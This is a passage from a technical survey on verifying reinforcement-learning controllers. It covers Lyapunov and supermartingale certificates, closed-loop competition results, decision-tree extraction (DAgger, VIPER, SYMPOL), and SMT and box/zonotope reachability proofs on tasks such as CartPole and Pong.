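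Much recent work tries to make these checks easier. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are by design positive everywhere except at the target, so the verifier has fewer conditions to prove. It leaves systems with more state variables to future work. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval bounds are often useless on large regions, and uses bounds on the function's curvature to tighten them. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural network to a simple quadratic function and checks the result with an SMT solver.

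### Bounds for random environments

When the environment is random, a verifier can bound the probability of failure using a *finite abstraction*, which divides the state space into finitely many regions. Bacci and Parker used one for their CartPole policies, whose pushes stick with probability 0.2.

For each region A and each outcome j, the verifier computes a set that contains every possible next state, and lists the regions that this set touches. Let u_k(A) be an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps from any state in A. It is 1 if A contains a failure state. Otherwise u₀(A) = 0, and

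$$u_k(A) = \sum_j p_j \max_{A' \in N_j(A)} u_{k-1}(A')$$

where p_j is the probability of outcome j and N_j(A) is the list of regions it can lead to. If the policy might choose either push somewhere in A, the verifier calculates the sum for both and keeps the larger one.

Suppose the normal outcome, with probability 0.8, always leads from A to a region with a bound of 0. The sticky outcome, with probability 0.2, leads to a region with a bound of 0 or one with a bound of 0.1, depending on the state in A. The bound for A is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, even if only a small part of A leads to the more dangerous region. Splitting A to separate that part from the rest gives most of the states a smaller bound.

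The number of regions limits this method. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 10,000 regions for CartPole's four variables, but a trillion for a drone with twelve.

Certificates for random environments do not need the grid. A *supermartingale* certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a state s is at most B(s). A verifier has to prove for every state that B does not increase on average.

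### The largest closed-loop proofs

Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for closed-loop verification of reinforcement learning policies. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of a yearly competition for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 tasks. Only the docking and navigation tasks are described as using reinforcement learning. Most of the other controllers learned by imitating an existing one. According to the report, closed-loop problems still lack a standard file format, which makes it harder for new tools to take part.

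The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove the required property on five of the tasks. The navigation task has two rows because it comes with two controllers. "Steps" is the number of decisions the proof covers.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
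| Driving to a target | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The quadrotor has the most state variables of any system verified in the competition. The proof shows that a quadrotor starting anywhere within 0.4 units of the origin in position and velocity climbs to the right height and stays there. CROWN-Reach had to divide the start set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a start set one-hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

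The largest network verified from its full start set was the driving controller, with 500 neurons. JuliaReach also verified the docking controller, with 512 neurons, after halving the range of starting velocities. No controller in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons. One-step verifiers work on much larger networks, and the VNN-COMP benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

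CartPole was difficult for most tools even though it has only four state variables. The controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, so a proof over ten seconds covers 500 decisions, and the error can grow at each one. The requirement is also stricter than in the usual version, because the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second on. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only after shrinking the start set to 40 percent of its width in each dimension, which is 2.6 percent of the original volume.

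On the full docking task, the episodes CORA simulated looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew too large to be useful, as in the halving example. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Kresse and colleagues did certify three docking policies, after small repairs. These policies divide the state space into boxes and take one fixed action in each, so the verifier doesn't need to bound a neural network.

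The four tools verified almost the same problems in 2026 as in 2025. The main change was speed. JuliaReach, for example, needed 14 minutes instead of 40 for a controller that balances a double pendulum. Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the verifier must also compute which memory states the policy could have reached. Marzari and colleagues list them as an open problem, along with teams of agents and policies based on transformers.

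The way a policy is trained can affect verification time more than its size does. The two navigation controllers have the same number of neurons and the same task, but CORA verified one about 180 times as fast as the other. That controller was trained on whole sets of states instead of single states, which made its behaviour easier to bound.

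## Extracting a decision tree from a neural policy

Decision trees are easier to verify than neural networks such as the docking policies that Kresse and colleagues certified, but they are harder to train. Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many small parameter changes, and a small change to a tree's threshold leaves almost every action unchanged. The common solution is to train a neural policy first and then fit a tree that imitates it. The neural policy serves as the *oracle*, which means a program can look up its action in any state and treat that action as the correct answer for the tree.

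### Why copying recorded actions fails

The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, records the states the oracle visits and the actions it takes, then fits a tree that predicts the action from the state. The tree may match the recordings almost perfectly and still fail when it controls the cart. A good CartPole oracle keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recordings contain hardly any states in which the pole leans by eight degrees. A few wrong pushes by the tree can make the pole lean that far, and the tree has little training data for such states. It is then more likely to push the wrong way again, which moves the cart and pole further from the states the oracle visited.

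Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let C be the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the imitator π̂ picks the wrong action in a share ε of the states that the oracle π* visits, then

$$C(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

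The probability of making a first mistake is at most Tε, and after that mistake the imitator may incur the full cost on each of up to T remaining steps. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, the extra cost can be as high as 40. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be 0.2. The bound is tight because the cost does grow with T² in some problems.

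More recordings don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller for the racing game Super Tux Kart to copy a human player on a track that floats in space. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and showed few recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained to copy a planning program kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planning program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings never showed how to get over one from right beside it.

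### Letting the tree act and the oracle label

Ross and colleagues propose *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects training data from the states the imitator itself visits. In the first round, the oracle acts and the program fits a tree to the oracle's decisions. In each later round, the latest tree acts, and the program records what the oracle would have done in each state the tree visited. The program adds these records to the data from all earlier rounds and fits a new tree. After the last round, it keeps the tree that does best in validation. If one tree lets the pole lean to eight degrees, the next tree's training data include that state and the oracle's push.

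In the racing game, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the average distance rose to about 3,000 units, in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Both experiments used linear controllers instead of trees, but the procedure is the same.

The bound for DAgger is

$$C(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the chosen type achieves on the states from all N rounds, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards. If the oracle can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows with T instead of T². If one wrong push is enough to drop the pole, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

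### VIPER

DAgger treats every disagreement with the oracle as equally bad, whereas VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, gives more weight to states where a mistake does more harm. On CartPole, for example, a wrong push can end the episode when the pole is about to fall but hardly matters when the pole is upright.

It needs the oracle's *Q-function*, Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the oracle from then on. The oracle's *value*, V*(s), is the expected return from following it straight away. The algorithm runs as follows:

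1. Start with an empty dataset D, and make the oracle the current policy.
2. Run M episodes with the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Label each state with the oracle's action.
4. Add the labelled states to D.
5. Draw a new dataset D′ from D, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight w(s).
6. Fit a tree to D′, make it the current policy, and go back to step 2.
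7. After N rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

Step 6 uses CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one test at a time, always choosing the test that best separates the actions. Without step 5, the procedure would be DAgger. The weight in step 5 is the oracle's value minus the value of the worst action:

$$w(s) \;=\; V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Here is an invented example for CartPole:

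| | Critical state | Harmless state |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | Leaning 11 degrees and falling | Almost upright |
| Value if the oracle acts | 400 | 400 |
| Value after the worst push | 4 | 399 |
| Weight | 396 | 1 |

Suppose D holds ten critical states and 990 harmless ones. The critical states have a total weight of 3,960 and the harmless ones 990, so critical states make up 1 percent of D but about 80 percent of D′. A tree that is wrong in all ten critical states and right everywhere else scores 99 percent on D but only about 20 percent on D′. If the tree is limited to a few tests, CART trained on D′ will use them to get the critical states right.

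Some oracles have no Q-function because their training adjusts action probabilities directly. For these, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability the oracle gives to each action. States where the oracle is almost certain then get a high weight. This is a weaker signal, since an oracle can be certain about a choice that hardly affects the return.

### What the bound promises

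With C now standing for the expected return with its sign reversed, Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at least one of the N policies satisfies

$$C(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi^*) + T\,\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$$

Here ε_N is a weighted error rate, in which each mistake counts for w(s) instead of 1. The policy's expected return is below the oracle's by at most Tε_N plus the last term, which grows at most logarithmically.

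The new bound has no factor u, but its weights contain the same losses, so it is better only if most mistakes fall in harmless states. Suppose the best tree errs in 1 percent of states, all harmless with a weight of 1. Over 500 steps, Tε_N is 500 × 0.01 × 1 = 5 points. With u = 396, the corresponding term in DAgger's bound is 396 × 500 × 0.01 = 1,980 points, nearly four times the maximum return.

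The bound limits only the expected cost, so it does not guarantee safety. A tree that drops the pole from a few starts in a million can easily satisfy it. The bound is also relative to the oracle, which may itself fail.

The bound also doesn't strictly apply to trees. The proof requires a learning method whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. According to Bastani and colleagues, no such method exists for trees, so they use CART as a heuristic. The bound also requires far more rounds than anyone runs. The number grows with the square of the largest weight times the square of T. If both are 200, as they could be in a 200-step version of CartPole, the product of the squares is 1.6 billion, before constants and logarithms. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes to extract their Pong tree.

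### Agreeing with the oracle and earning nothing

Bastani and colleagues also construct a problem in which counting disagreements leads to choosing the wrong policy. In a version with concrete numbers, the states form a row from −99 to 99, and an episode starts at 0 and lasts up to 300 steps. The policy can move left or right, and from state −98 it can also go down to collect 300 points. State 99 is worth 299.5 points, and state −99 is worth nothing. Each end state has only one action, which ends the episode.

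The oracle moves left to −98 and then down. It also moves left from states on the right, because it has time to reach the larger prize.

| Policy | Decisions that differ from the oracle's | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 of 100 | 0 |
| Always right | 99 of 100 | 299.5 |

A learner that counts disagreements would choose "always left", whose only mistake is to walk past the prize at state −98. That mistake loses 300 points of return, while "always right" loses only 0.5 points in total. A learner that weights each mistake by the return it loses would therefore correctly choose "always right".

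The weight VIPER uses would not solve this problem. Choosing an unavailable action ends the episode with no points, so in almost every state the worst action is to go down, which loses all 300 points. Every state from −98 to 98 gets the same weight, so "always left" again looks better. The weight measures how much reward the worst action would lose, which can be far more than the tree's own mistake loses. This problem does not arise with only two actions, as in CartPole, because the only wrong action is also the worst one.

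### How large the trees are

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on the Atari game Pong. Their oracle took the screen image as input, while the trees took a few numbers extracted from it, such as the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. Scores range from −21 to 21. The table gives the number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
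|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

DAgger needed ten times as many nodes as VIPER to reach a perfect score, and larger trees take longer to verify. VIPER itself needed six times as many nodes to score a perfect 21 as to score 20. The tree extracted for a simulated running robot with continuous actions had 9,757 nodes, which is too many for a person to read, although a program may still be able to check it.

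The weighting seems to matter less for small trees. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) tested trees limited to a depth of five, meaning at most five tests before an action. VIPER's trees averaged 457 on CartPole and −200 on the moon-landing task LunarLander, while those from a version of DAgger averaged 446 and −197. The results at depth eight were also close. The large saving on Pong may therefore not apply to trees small enough for a person to read.

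### When the best small tree is a poor imitation

An oracle's complexity is not limited during training, so a small tree may be unable to copy its behaviour. *SPOT* (2025), a study of optimising tree policies, calls this a fundamental limitation of imitation.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) uses a driving task to show how imitating an oracle can fail when the tree is shallow. A car travels 50 units along a road with three lanes. One lane has no potholes but gives 10 percent less reward, and the car loses 5 points for each pothole it hits in the other two. A good oracle switches lanes to avoid every pothole, but a tree needs many tests on the car's position to do the same. A shallow tree should stay in the pothole-free lane and collect about 45 of the 50 points. VIPER instead trained its shallow trees to imitate the lane changes, and they hit potholes.

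Imitation can fail even when a tiny tree is optimal. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) uses a grid of four squares, where a tree with one test can reach the goal from every square by moving right or down. At the goal, all actions are equally good, and an oracle that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list usually moves left there. The oracle then uses three different actions, which a tree with one test cannot copy because it has only two leaves. DAgger and VIPER found the optimal tree less often when imitating this oracle than when imitating one that broke ties at random, although both oracles were optimal.

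### Training a tree directly on reward

One alternative is to train the tree directly, without an oracle. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, uses a *straight-through* estimate. Each test still gives a definite yes or no when the tree acts, but the program treats it as a smooth S-shaped curve when calculating gradients. The program can then use PPO to adjust the tested variables, the thresholds and the actions in the leaves. A neural network estimates state values during training, but the finished policy does not use it.

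SYMPOL starts with a full tree of depth seven, which has 255 nodes, and then removes branches that no state can reach. Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees trained to imitate a neural policy with a version of DAgger. Each return in the table is an average over 25 episodes, five for each of five training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | SYMPOL | Imitation, depth 5 | Imitation, depth 8 |
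|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |
| Average number of nodes | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 |

The directly trained trees did much better on LunarLander and Pendulum, with fewer nodes. On Acrobot and MountainCar the deeper imitated trees did about as well. No tree was good at LunarLander, where the neural policies averaged 241. Twenty-five episodes are too few to learn much about rare failures, but the gap on Pendulum is too large to be due to chance.

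How well an imitation tree performs also depends on how its oracle was trained, even when the oracles score the same. Marton and colleagues repeated the experiment with A2C, an older training algorithm. The neural policy still scored 500 on CartPole, but the trees imitating it fell to 295 at depth five and 223 at depth eight. SYMPOL stayed at 500. They suspect that A2C's policies are less settled and harder to copy, but they did not test this.

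Marton and colleagues also argue that a directly trained tree is a more faithful explanation, because it is exactly the policy that training optimised. This difference matters if someone uses an extracted tree to understand a neural policy that stays in service. If the extracted tree replaces the neural policy, people can read the tree that makes the decisions, as they can with a directly trained tree, and its return reflects any loss from imitation.

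### Making the tests part of the task

SYMPOL needs a maximum depth before training starts. Topin and colleagues change the task so that the learner decides how many tests to use. At the start of each decision, the agent knows only the range of each state variable. It can test a variable for a small penalty, for example to find out whether the pole's angle is above zero, and the result narrows that variable's range. It can also push the cart, which resets all the ranges. They call the new task an *iterative bounding MDP*.

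The agent's policy may use the ranges but not the exact state, so its tests and pushes form a decision tree even if a neural network chooses them. To extract the tree, a program starts from the full ranges, runs the network to get the next test or push, and follows both possible results of every test. The resulting tree is an exact copy of the policy. In a simulated production task, Topin and colleagues got trees with an average depth of 3.9, compared with 6.0 for VIPER's trees at the same return. The penalty discourages unnecessary tests, whereas an imitator copies complications that the oracle was not penalized for.

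Kohler and colleagues show why this method is hard to train. Hiding the exact state makes the task *partially observable*, meaning that many states look the same to the agent. Finding the best policy that uses only the current observation is then NP-hard. On the four-square grid, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found the optimal one-test tree in 3 percent of runs. When it could use the full state, it found an optimal policy in 50 percent of runs.

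Kohler and colleagues also tried to reproduce the original CartPole results, with trees of depth two and episodes of up to 200 steps. Topin and colleagues had reported average returns between 198.7 and 200. The best setting that Kohler and colleagues found averaged 139, and the most common trees repeated one action and scored about 10. A typical imitated tree scored 185, and the best VIPER tree scored 200. Part of the difference between the two groups' results could come from how they limited depth. Topin and colleagues describe forbidding further tests after a set number. Kohler and colleagues instead ended the episode or penalized the agent when it tested too often.

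They recommend that researchers focus on imitation or on fixed-shape trees, such as SYMPOL's. Their results don't contradict those of Marton and colleagues, because training a fixed-shape tree avoids the hidden-state problem.

### Searching for the best small tree

If the tree can be very small, a program can try every possible tree. The method of Demirović and colleagues needs only a deterministic simulator with a finite list of actions, not an oracle or the equations of motion. The user chooses a maximum tree size and a grid of allowed thresholds. The program runs the candidate trees from the given start states and returns the best one. If there are several start states, it ranks trees by their worst result instead of their average.

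The number of candidate trees grows exponentially with the number of tests in the tree. Ten thresholds for each of CartPole's four variables give 40 possible tests. A full tree with three tests and four leaves then has 40³ × 2⁴, or about a million, possible versions. A full tree with seven tests and eight leaves has about 42 trillion.

The program can skip many trees and still find the best one. Suppose a tree tests whether the pole's angle is at least 1 degree, and the smallest angle that passed the test during the episode was 2.3 degrees. Raising the threshold to 2 degrees would not change any decision, so the episode would be identical. The program therefore skips 2 degrees and tries 3 next. It also abandons a tree as soon as that tree can no longer beat the best one so far.

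For CartPole trees of depth two and 100 start states, this reduced the number of trees the program had to run from 2.2 million to 88,000, and the time from 7.5 seconds to 1.3 seconds. At depth three, with ten thresholds per variable, the search took 24 minutes on average. With 15 thresholds it took ten seconds, because the finer grid included a tree that kept the pole up for the maximum of 10,000 steps, so the search could stop when it found that tree.

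This method can't handle large trees or systems with many state variables. But if the search finishes without finding a tree that meets the requirement from the given starting states, no tree of that size with those thresholds meets it. When imitation or direct training fails to produce such a tree, one might still exist.

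## Verifying a decision-tree policy

A guarantee for every start state requires a proof, whether the tree comes from imitation, training on reward or exhaustive search. The tree's action is fixed within each leaf's box, so the verifier only has to analyze the environment's equations there.

A verifier can write a whole episode as constraints and use a solver to search for a violation, or it can follow boxes of states from step to step and split them at the tree's thresholds. Marzari and colleagues divide verifiers for neural policies into the same two groups.

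A system with one state variable is enough to show both methods. The tree has a single test:

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s_t + 0.3 & \text{if } s_t \le 0.5 \\ s_t - 0.4 & \text{if } s_t > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The start set is [0.4, 0.6], and the requirement is that s stays between 0 and 1.

### Writing an episode as constraints

The verifier introduces one variable for the state at each step and links neighbouring steps with a formula, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

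$$(s_t \le 0.5 \,\wedge\, s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.3) \;\vee\; (s_t > 0.5 \,\wedge\, s_{t+1} = s_t - 0.4)$$

It then adds the start set and the negation of the requirement, that some state lies below 0 or above 1. Any solution to these constraints is an episode that breaks the requirement. If the solver proves there is no solution, the requirement holds from every start state.

Over two steps, the tree could choose its actions in four ways. It can't add twice, because s₀ is at least 0.4, so the first addition makes s₁ at least 0.7, which is above the threshold. It can't subtract twice, because the first subtraction makes s₁ at most 0.2. Adding once and subtracting once, in either order, gives s₂ = s₀ − 0.1, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5, while s₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.8. The constraints therefore have no solution, which proves that the policy is safe for two steps.

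For a larger tree, each leaf adds one alternative to the formula. Each alternative consists of the tests on the path to that leaf and the equations of motion with that leaf's action. If those equations are linear or piecewise linear, every constraint is a linear equation or inequality, and SMT solvers handle these well.

### A tree that plays Pong

Bastani and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3 to check a decision-tree policy for their toy version of Pong. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 units high, with a wall in place of the opponent. The policy moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom edge and loses if the ball gets past it. The state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position.

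The neural oracle got the maximum score of 250 in all 50 of its test episodes, and the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it also played perfectly. By the formula for a perfect record, the failure probability could still be as high as 5.8 percent after 50 episodes without a failure.

The property was that the policy never loses, however long the game lasts. A solver can't handle infinitely many steps, so Bastani and colleagues reduced the property to a finite one. They assumed that the ball's vertical speed is always at least 1, so it can travel down the screen and back up within 40 steps. They asked whether a ball that starts anywhere in the upper half of the screen always returns to the upper half within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from there, and the game never ends.

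Z3 found a start from which the tree can lose. If the ball begins close to one side, the paddle moves back and forth and can let the ball past. Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand and found two repairs, either of which was enough:

- They added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the region where the tree had made a clearly bad choice.
- They left the tree alone and made the paddle one unit longer.

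After each repair, Z3 proved that the policy never loses. Every check took less than five seconds, although a tree with 16 leaves allows about 10⁴⁸ sequences of leaves over 40 steps. Most of these sequences contradict the equations of motion, as adding twice does in the one-variable example, and the solver can discard them in large groups. Lengthening the paddle changes the environment instead of the policy, so only someone who can redesign the machine can make this repair.

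The neural oracle did not fail in the case that Z3 found, so the failure came from the extraction. But Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the oracle failed in other cases. They could rule out failures only for the repaired tree.

### Ten steps of CartPole

Bastani and colleagues also trained a policy to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect score, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

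Ten steps are a fifth of a second of simulated time. In the experiments of Kohler and colleagues, trees that always pushed in the same direction also lasted about ten steps. A ten-step proof therefore rules out little more than the worst possible policies. The proof also holds only for the linear approximation of the dynamics, and Bastani and colleagues did not bound the difference between that approximation and the real equations. They suggest that upper and lower linear bounds on the equations could solve this problem.

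*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) repeated the ten-step proof for mixtures of trees. In a mixture, each tree has a linear formula that scores the state, and the tree with the highest score picks the action. The original scores contain exponentials, which SMT solvers handle badly, but the exponentials don't change which score is highest, so the verifier can compare the linear formulas directly. All the mixtures passed. The proofs took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds for mixtures of two trees and up to 336 seconds for mixtures of eight. The number of trees affected the time more than their depth did.

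One of these mixtures consists of two trees without any tests, so it amounts to a single rule. It pushes right if

$$2.18\,x + 7.22\,v + 20.64\,\theta + 25.33\,\omega > -1$$

and left otherwise. An ordinary tree can only imitate this slanted boundary with a staircase of tests. On a small grid task with a diagonal boundary, Vasic and colleagues found that an ordinary tree needed 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid, while a mixture always needed three. For a solver, a slanted boundary is just one more linear inequality. For a verifier that works with boxes it is a problem, because a slanted cut through a box does not leave two boxes.

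### How close a state is to a different action

Some useful properties of a tree don't involve the environment. One is the distance from a state to the nearest state in which the tree would act differently. If no sensor is off by more than this distance, the errors can't change the action.

To compute it, suppose that a leaf's box confines each variable i to the interval from lᵢ to uᵢ. The distance from state s to the box is the largest change that any one variable needs:

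$$d(s, \text{leaf}) = \max_i \, \max(l_i - s_i,\; s_i - u_i,\; 0)$$

The answer is the smallest such distance among the leaves with a different action.

*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) includes a CartPole decision tree that pushes left if the pole's angle θ ≤ −0.014 or its angular velocity ω ≤ −0.201, and right otherwise. At θ = 0.01 and ω = 0.05, the tree pushes right. To change this, the angle would have to fall by 0.024 or the angular velocity by 0.251, so the distance to the nearest state where the tree pushes left is 0.024.

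The result depends on the units. If the angle were in degrees and the angular velocity still in radians per second, the angle would have to change by 1.4, so the distance would instead be 0.251, the change in angular velocity. An engineer should therefore first rescale each variable by the error expected from its sensor.

Bastani and colleagues computed this distance for their 769-node tree for Atari Pong, for which they had no equations of motion. At five random states it ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds. For the 7,967-node tree that DAgger needed to reach the same score, each calculation took 36 to 40 seconds. A large distance shows only that small errors would not change the chosen action, which may still be wrong.

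### A perfect score without stability

A CartPole policy can score perfectly while the pole swings back and forth for the whole episode. *Stability* is a stronger requirement. The system must return to the balance point and settle there from every state in some region around it. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree to keep the pole up without moving the cart to the right. It got the maximum return of 200, but neither the tree nor its neural oracle was stable. The system can't settle under a tree that can only push left or right at full strength, because each push moves the cart again.

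They then used a different oracle, a control theory method that uses a model of the dynamics to calculate how hard to push. The extracted tree had one test and two leaves, each with a linear formula for the force instead of a fixed push. This tree also scored 200, and this time they could prove stability.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a matrix. Near the balance point only one leaf is active, so the policy reduces to that leaf's linear formula. Bastani and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a polynomial of degree five. The requirement that V decrease then becomes an inequality between polynomials, which a computer can prove by writing the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares. The calculation took 3.9 seconds. The stable region it found contains every state within 0.03 of balance in all four variables. These states form a box with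 13 percent of the volume of CartPole's start set.

The argument has a gap. Bastani and colleagues take the stable region to be the overlap between the leaf's box and the region where the linear formula is stable. An episode that starts in this overlap could cross the threshold into the other leaf, where V might increase. The proof is complete only if c is small enough that the whole region {V ≤ c} lies inside the leaf's box.

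### Following boxes through the tree

The other method starts with the whole start set and computes where it goes. In the one-variable example, the start set [0.4, 0.6] straddles the threshold at 0.5, so the verifier cuts it there and moves each piece separately:

$$[0.4, 0.5] + 0.3 = [0.7, 0.8], \qquad (0.5, 0.6] - 0.4 = (0.1, 0.2]$$

(A round bracket means the interval excludes that endpoint.) At the next step, neither piece straddles the threshold. The upper piece moves to [0.3, 0.4] and the lower piece to (0.4, 0.5]. Together they make [0.3, 0.5], which matches the result from the constraints.

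Without the cut, the verifier could only bound the action between −0.4 and 0.3. Its range for s would be [0, 0.9] after one step and [−0.4, 1.2] after two, so it could no longer prove that s stays between 0 and 1.

The same calculation can prove safety for ever. Take the interval (0.1, 0.8], which contains the start set, and cut it at the threshold:

$$(0.1, 0.5] + 0.3 = (0.4, 0.8], \qquad (0.5, 0.8] - 0.4 = (0.1, 0.4]$$

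Both results lie inside (0.1, 0.8], so a state in this interval can never leave it, and s always stays between 0 and 1. The verifier can compute the interval instead of guessing it. If it continues from [0.3, 0.5], the next two sets are [0.6, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.4]. By then the sets it has computed cover all of (0.1, 0.8], so no later step adds a new state.

König and colleagues apply this method to trees with several variables. Let Rⱼ be the box of leaf j and aⱼ its action. For every box b in the current collection, the verifier computes

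$$\hat f(b \cap R_j,\; a_j) \quad \text{for every leaf } j \text{ that } b \text{ touches}$$

where f̂ encloses the results of the equations of motion in a new box. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so cutting causes no error. All the error comes from f̂. To keep a proof valid on a real computer, König and colleagues round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

If a box leaves the safe set, the verifier stops and reports how many steps it has proved. To prove that the policy reaches a goal, such as the hilltop in MountainCar, the verifier sets aside each box that lies entirely inside the goal region. The proof succeeds if every box has been set aside by the horizon.

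The number of boxes can grow quickly because a tree with four leaves can cut each box into four pieces at every step. After 200 steps there could be 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, boxes. In practice, most boxes lie within one leaf at any given step, so they are not cut. König and colleagues also discard duplicates and any box that lies inside another with the same latest action, without affecting the result.

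### Boxes and zonotopes

Boxes represent the effect of a tree's tests exactly, but they often represent the effect of motion poorly. Suppose that position and velocity each lie between −1 and 1, and that a step adds the velocity to the position. After the step, the possible states form a parallelogram with an area of 4. The smallest box around it runs from −2 to 2 in position and from −1 to 1 in velocity, so its area is 8. Half of the box contains only states that can't occur, such as a position of 2 with a velocity of −1, which would require a previous position of 3.

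A zonotope can represent the parallelogram exactly, because it can be sheared. But a test such as "x ≤ 0" cuts this parallelogram into two triangles. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre and triangles are not, so the verifier has to enclose each triangle in a larger zonotope.

The choice between boxes and zonotopes depends on which error is larger. CartPole policies constantly switch between left and right, which causes many cuts, so König and colleagues used boxes. In MountainCar, position and velocity are strongly linked, so they used zonotopes. They also divided the start positions into 16,384 narrow strips and followed each one separately.

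They tried this on six MountainCar trees before any repair. For an average of 55.7 percent of the strips, the verifier could prove that a car starting there reaches the goal within 200 steps. The average return was 84, not far below the 94 that Marton and colleagues reported for the same kind of tree. But the return was measured over episodes of up to 999 steps, so a car that missed the 200-step deadline could still collect the reward for reaching the goal.

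### Motion between decisions

A real machine keeps moving between decisions. A drone could be inside its permitted corridor at every decision and still leave it briefly in between. A proof that covers only the decision times would not rule this out.

Schilling and colleagues developed the first algorithm that verifies decision trees in continuous time. It represents the states during one control period as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial with a small error interval, and includes time as a variable. Evaluating the polynomial over the whole period gives a set that contains every state the machine passes through, and the algorithm compares this set with the unsafe states. Evaluating it at the end of the period gives the states at the next decision. If these states lie on both sides of a threshold in the tree, the algorithm encloses them in a box and splits the box at the threshold. Enclosing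 the states in a box is the main source of error.

Their trees imitate neural policies, and the verifier proved the required property for all of them:

| System | Nodes in the tree | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 177 | It follows the corridor to the end in 30 decisions |
| CartPole | 5 | The pole stays within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of upright for ever |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum | 7 and 9 | The free end reaches the required height |
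| MountainCar | 9 | The car reaches the top within 132 steps |

Each proof took less than seven minutes on a laptop. Two of the systems had small start sets. MountainCar started from 30 percent of the usual positions, and Acrobot from one point and a square a thousandth of a radian wide, always at rest.

The CartPole proof covers unlimited time because the verifier found that new boxes lay entirely inside earlier ones, as in the one-variable example. But the proof concerns only the pole. The tree ignores the cart's position and velocity, which do not affect the pole's motion on a frictionless track, so Schilling and colleagues could look for such boxes in two variables instead of four. Nothing in the tree keeps the cart near the centre, so the proof does not show that the cart stays within 2.4 units, which the standard task also requires.

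In their experience, the size of the tree matters less than how often the set of states straddles a threshold. The verifier doesn't have to cut the set if the leaves on both sides have the same action. In a preliminary attempt, they could not verify a policy that must first swing the pole up from hanging down.

### Trees can still be hard to verify

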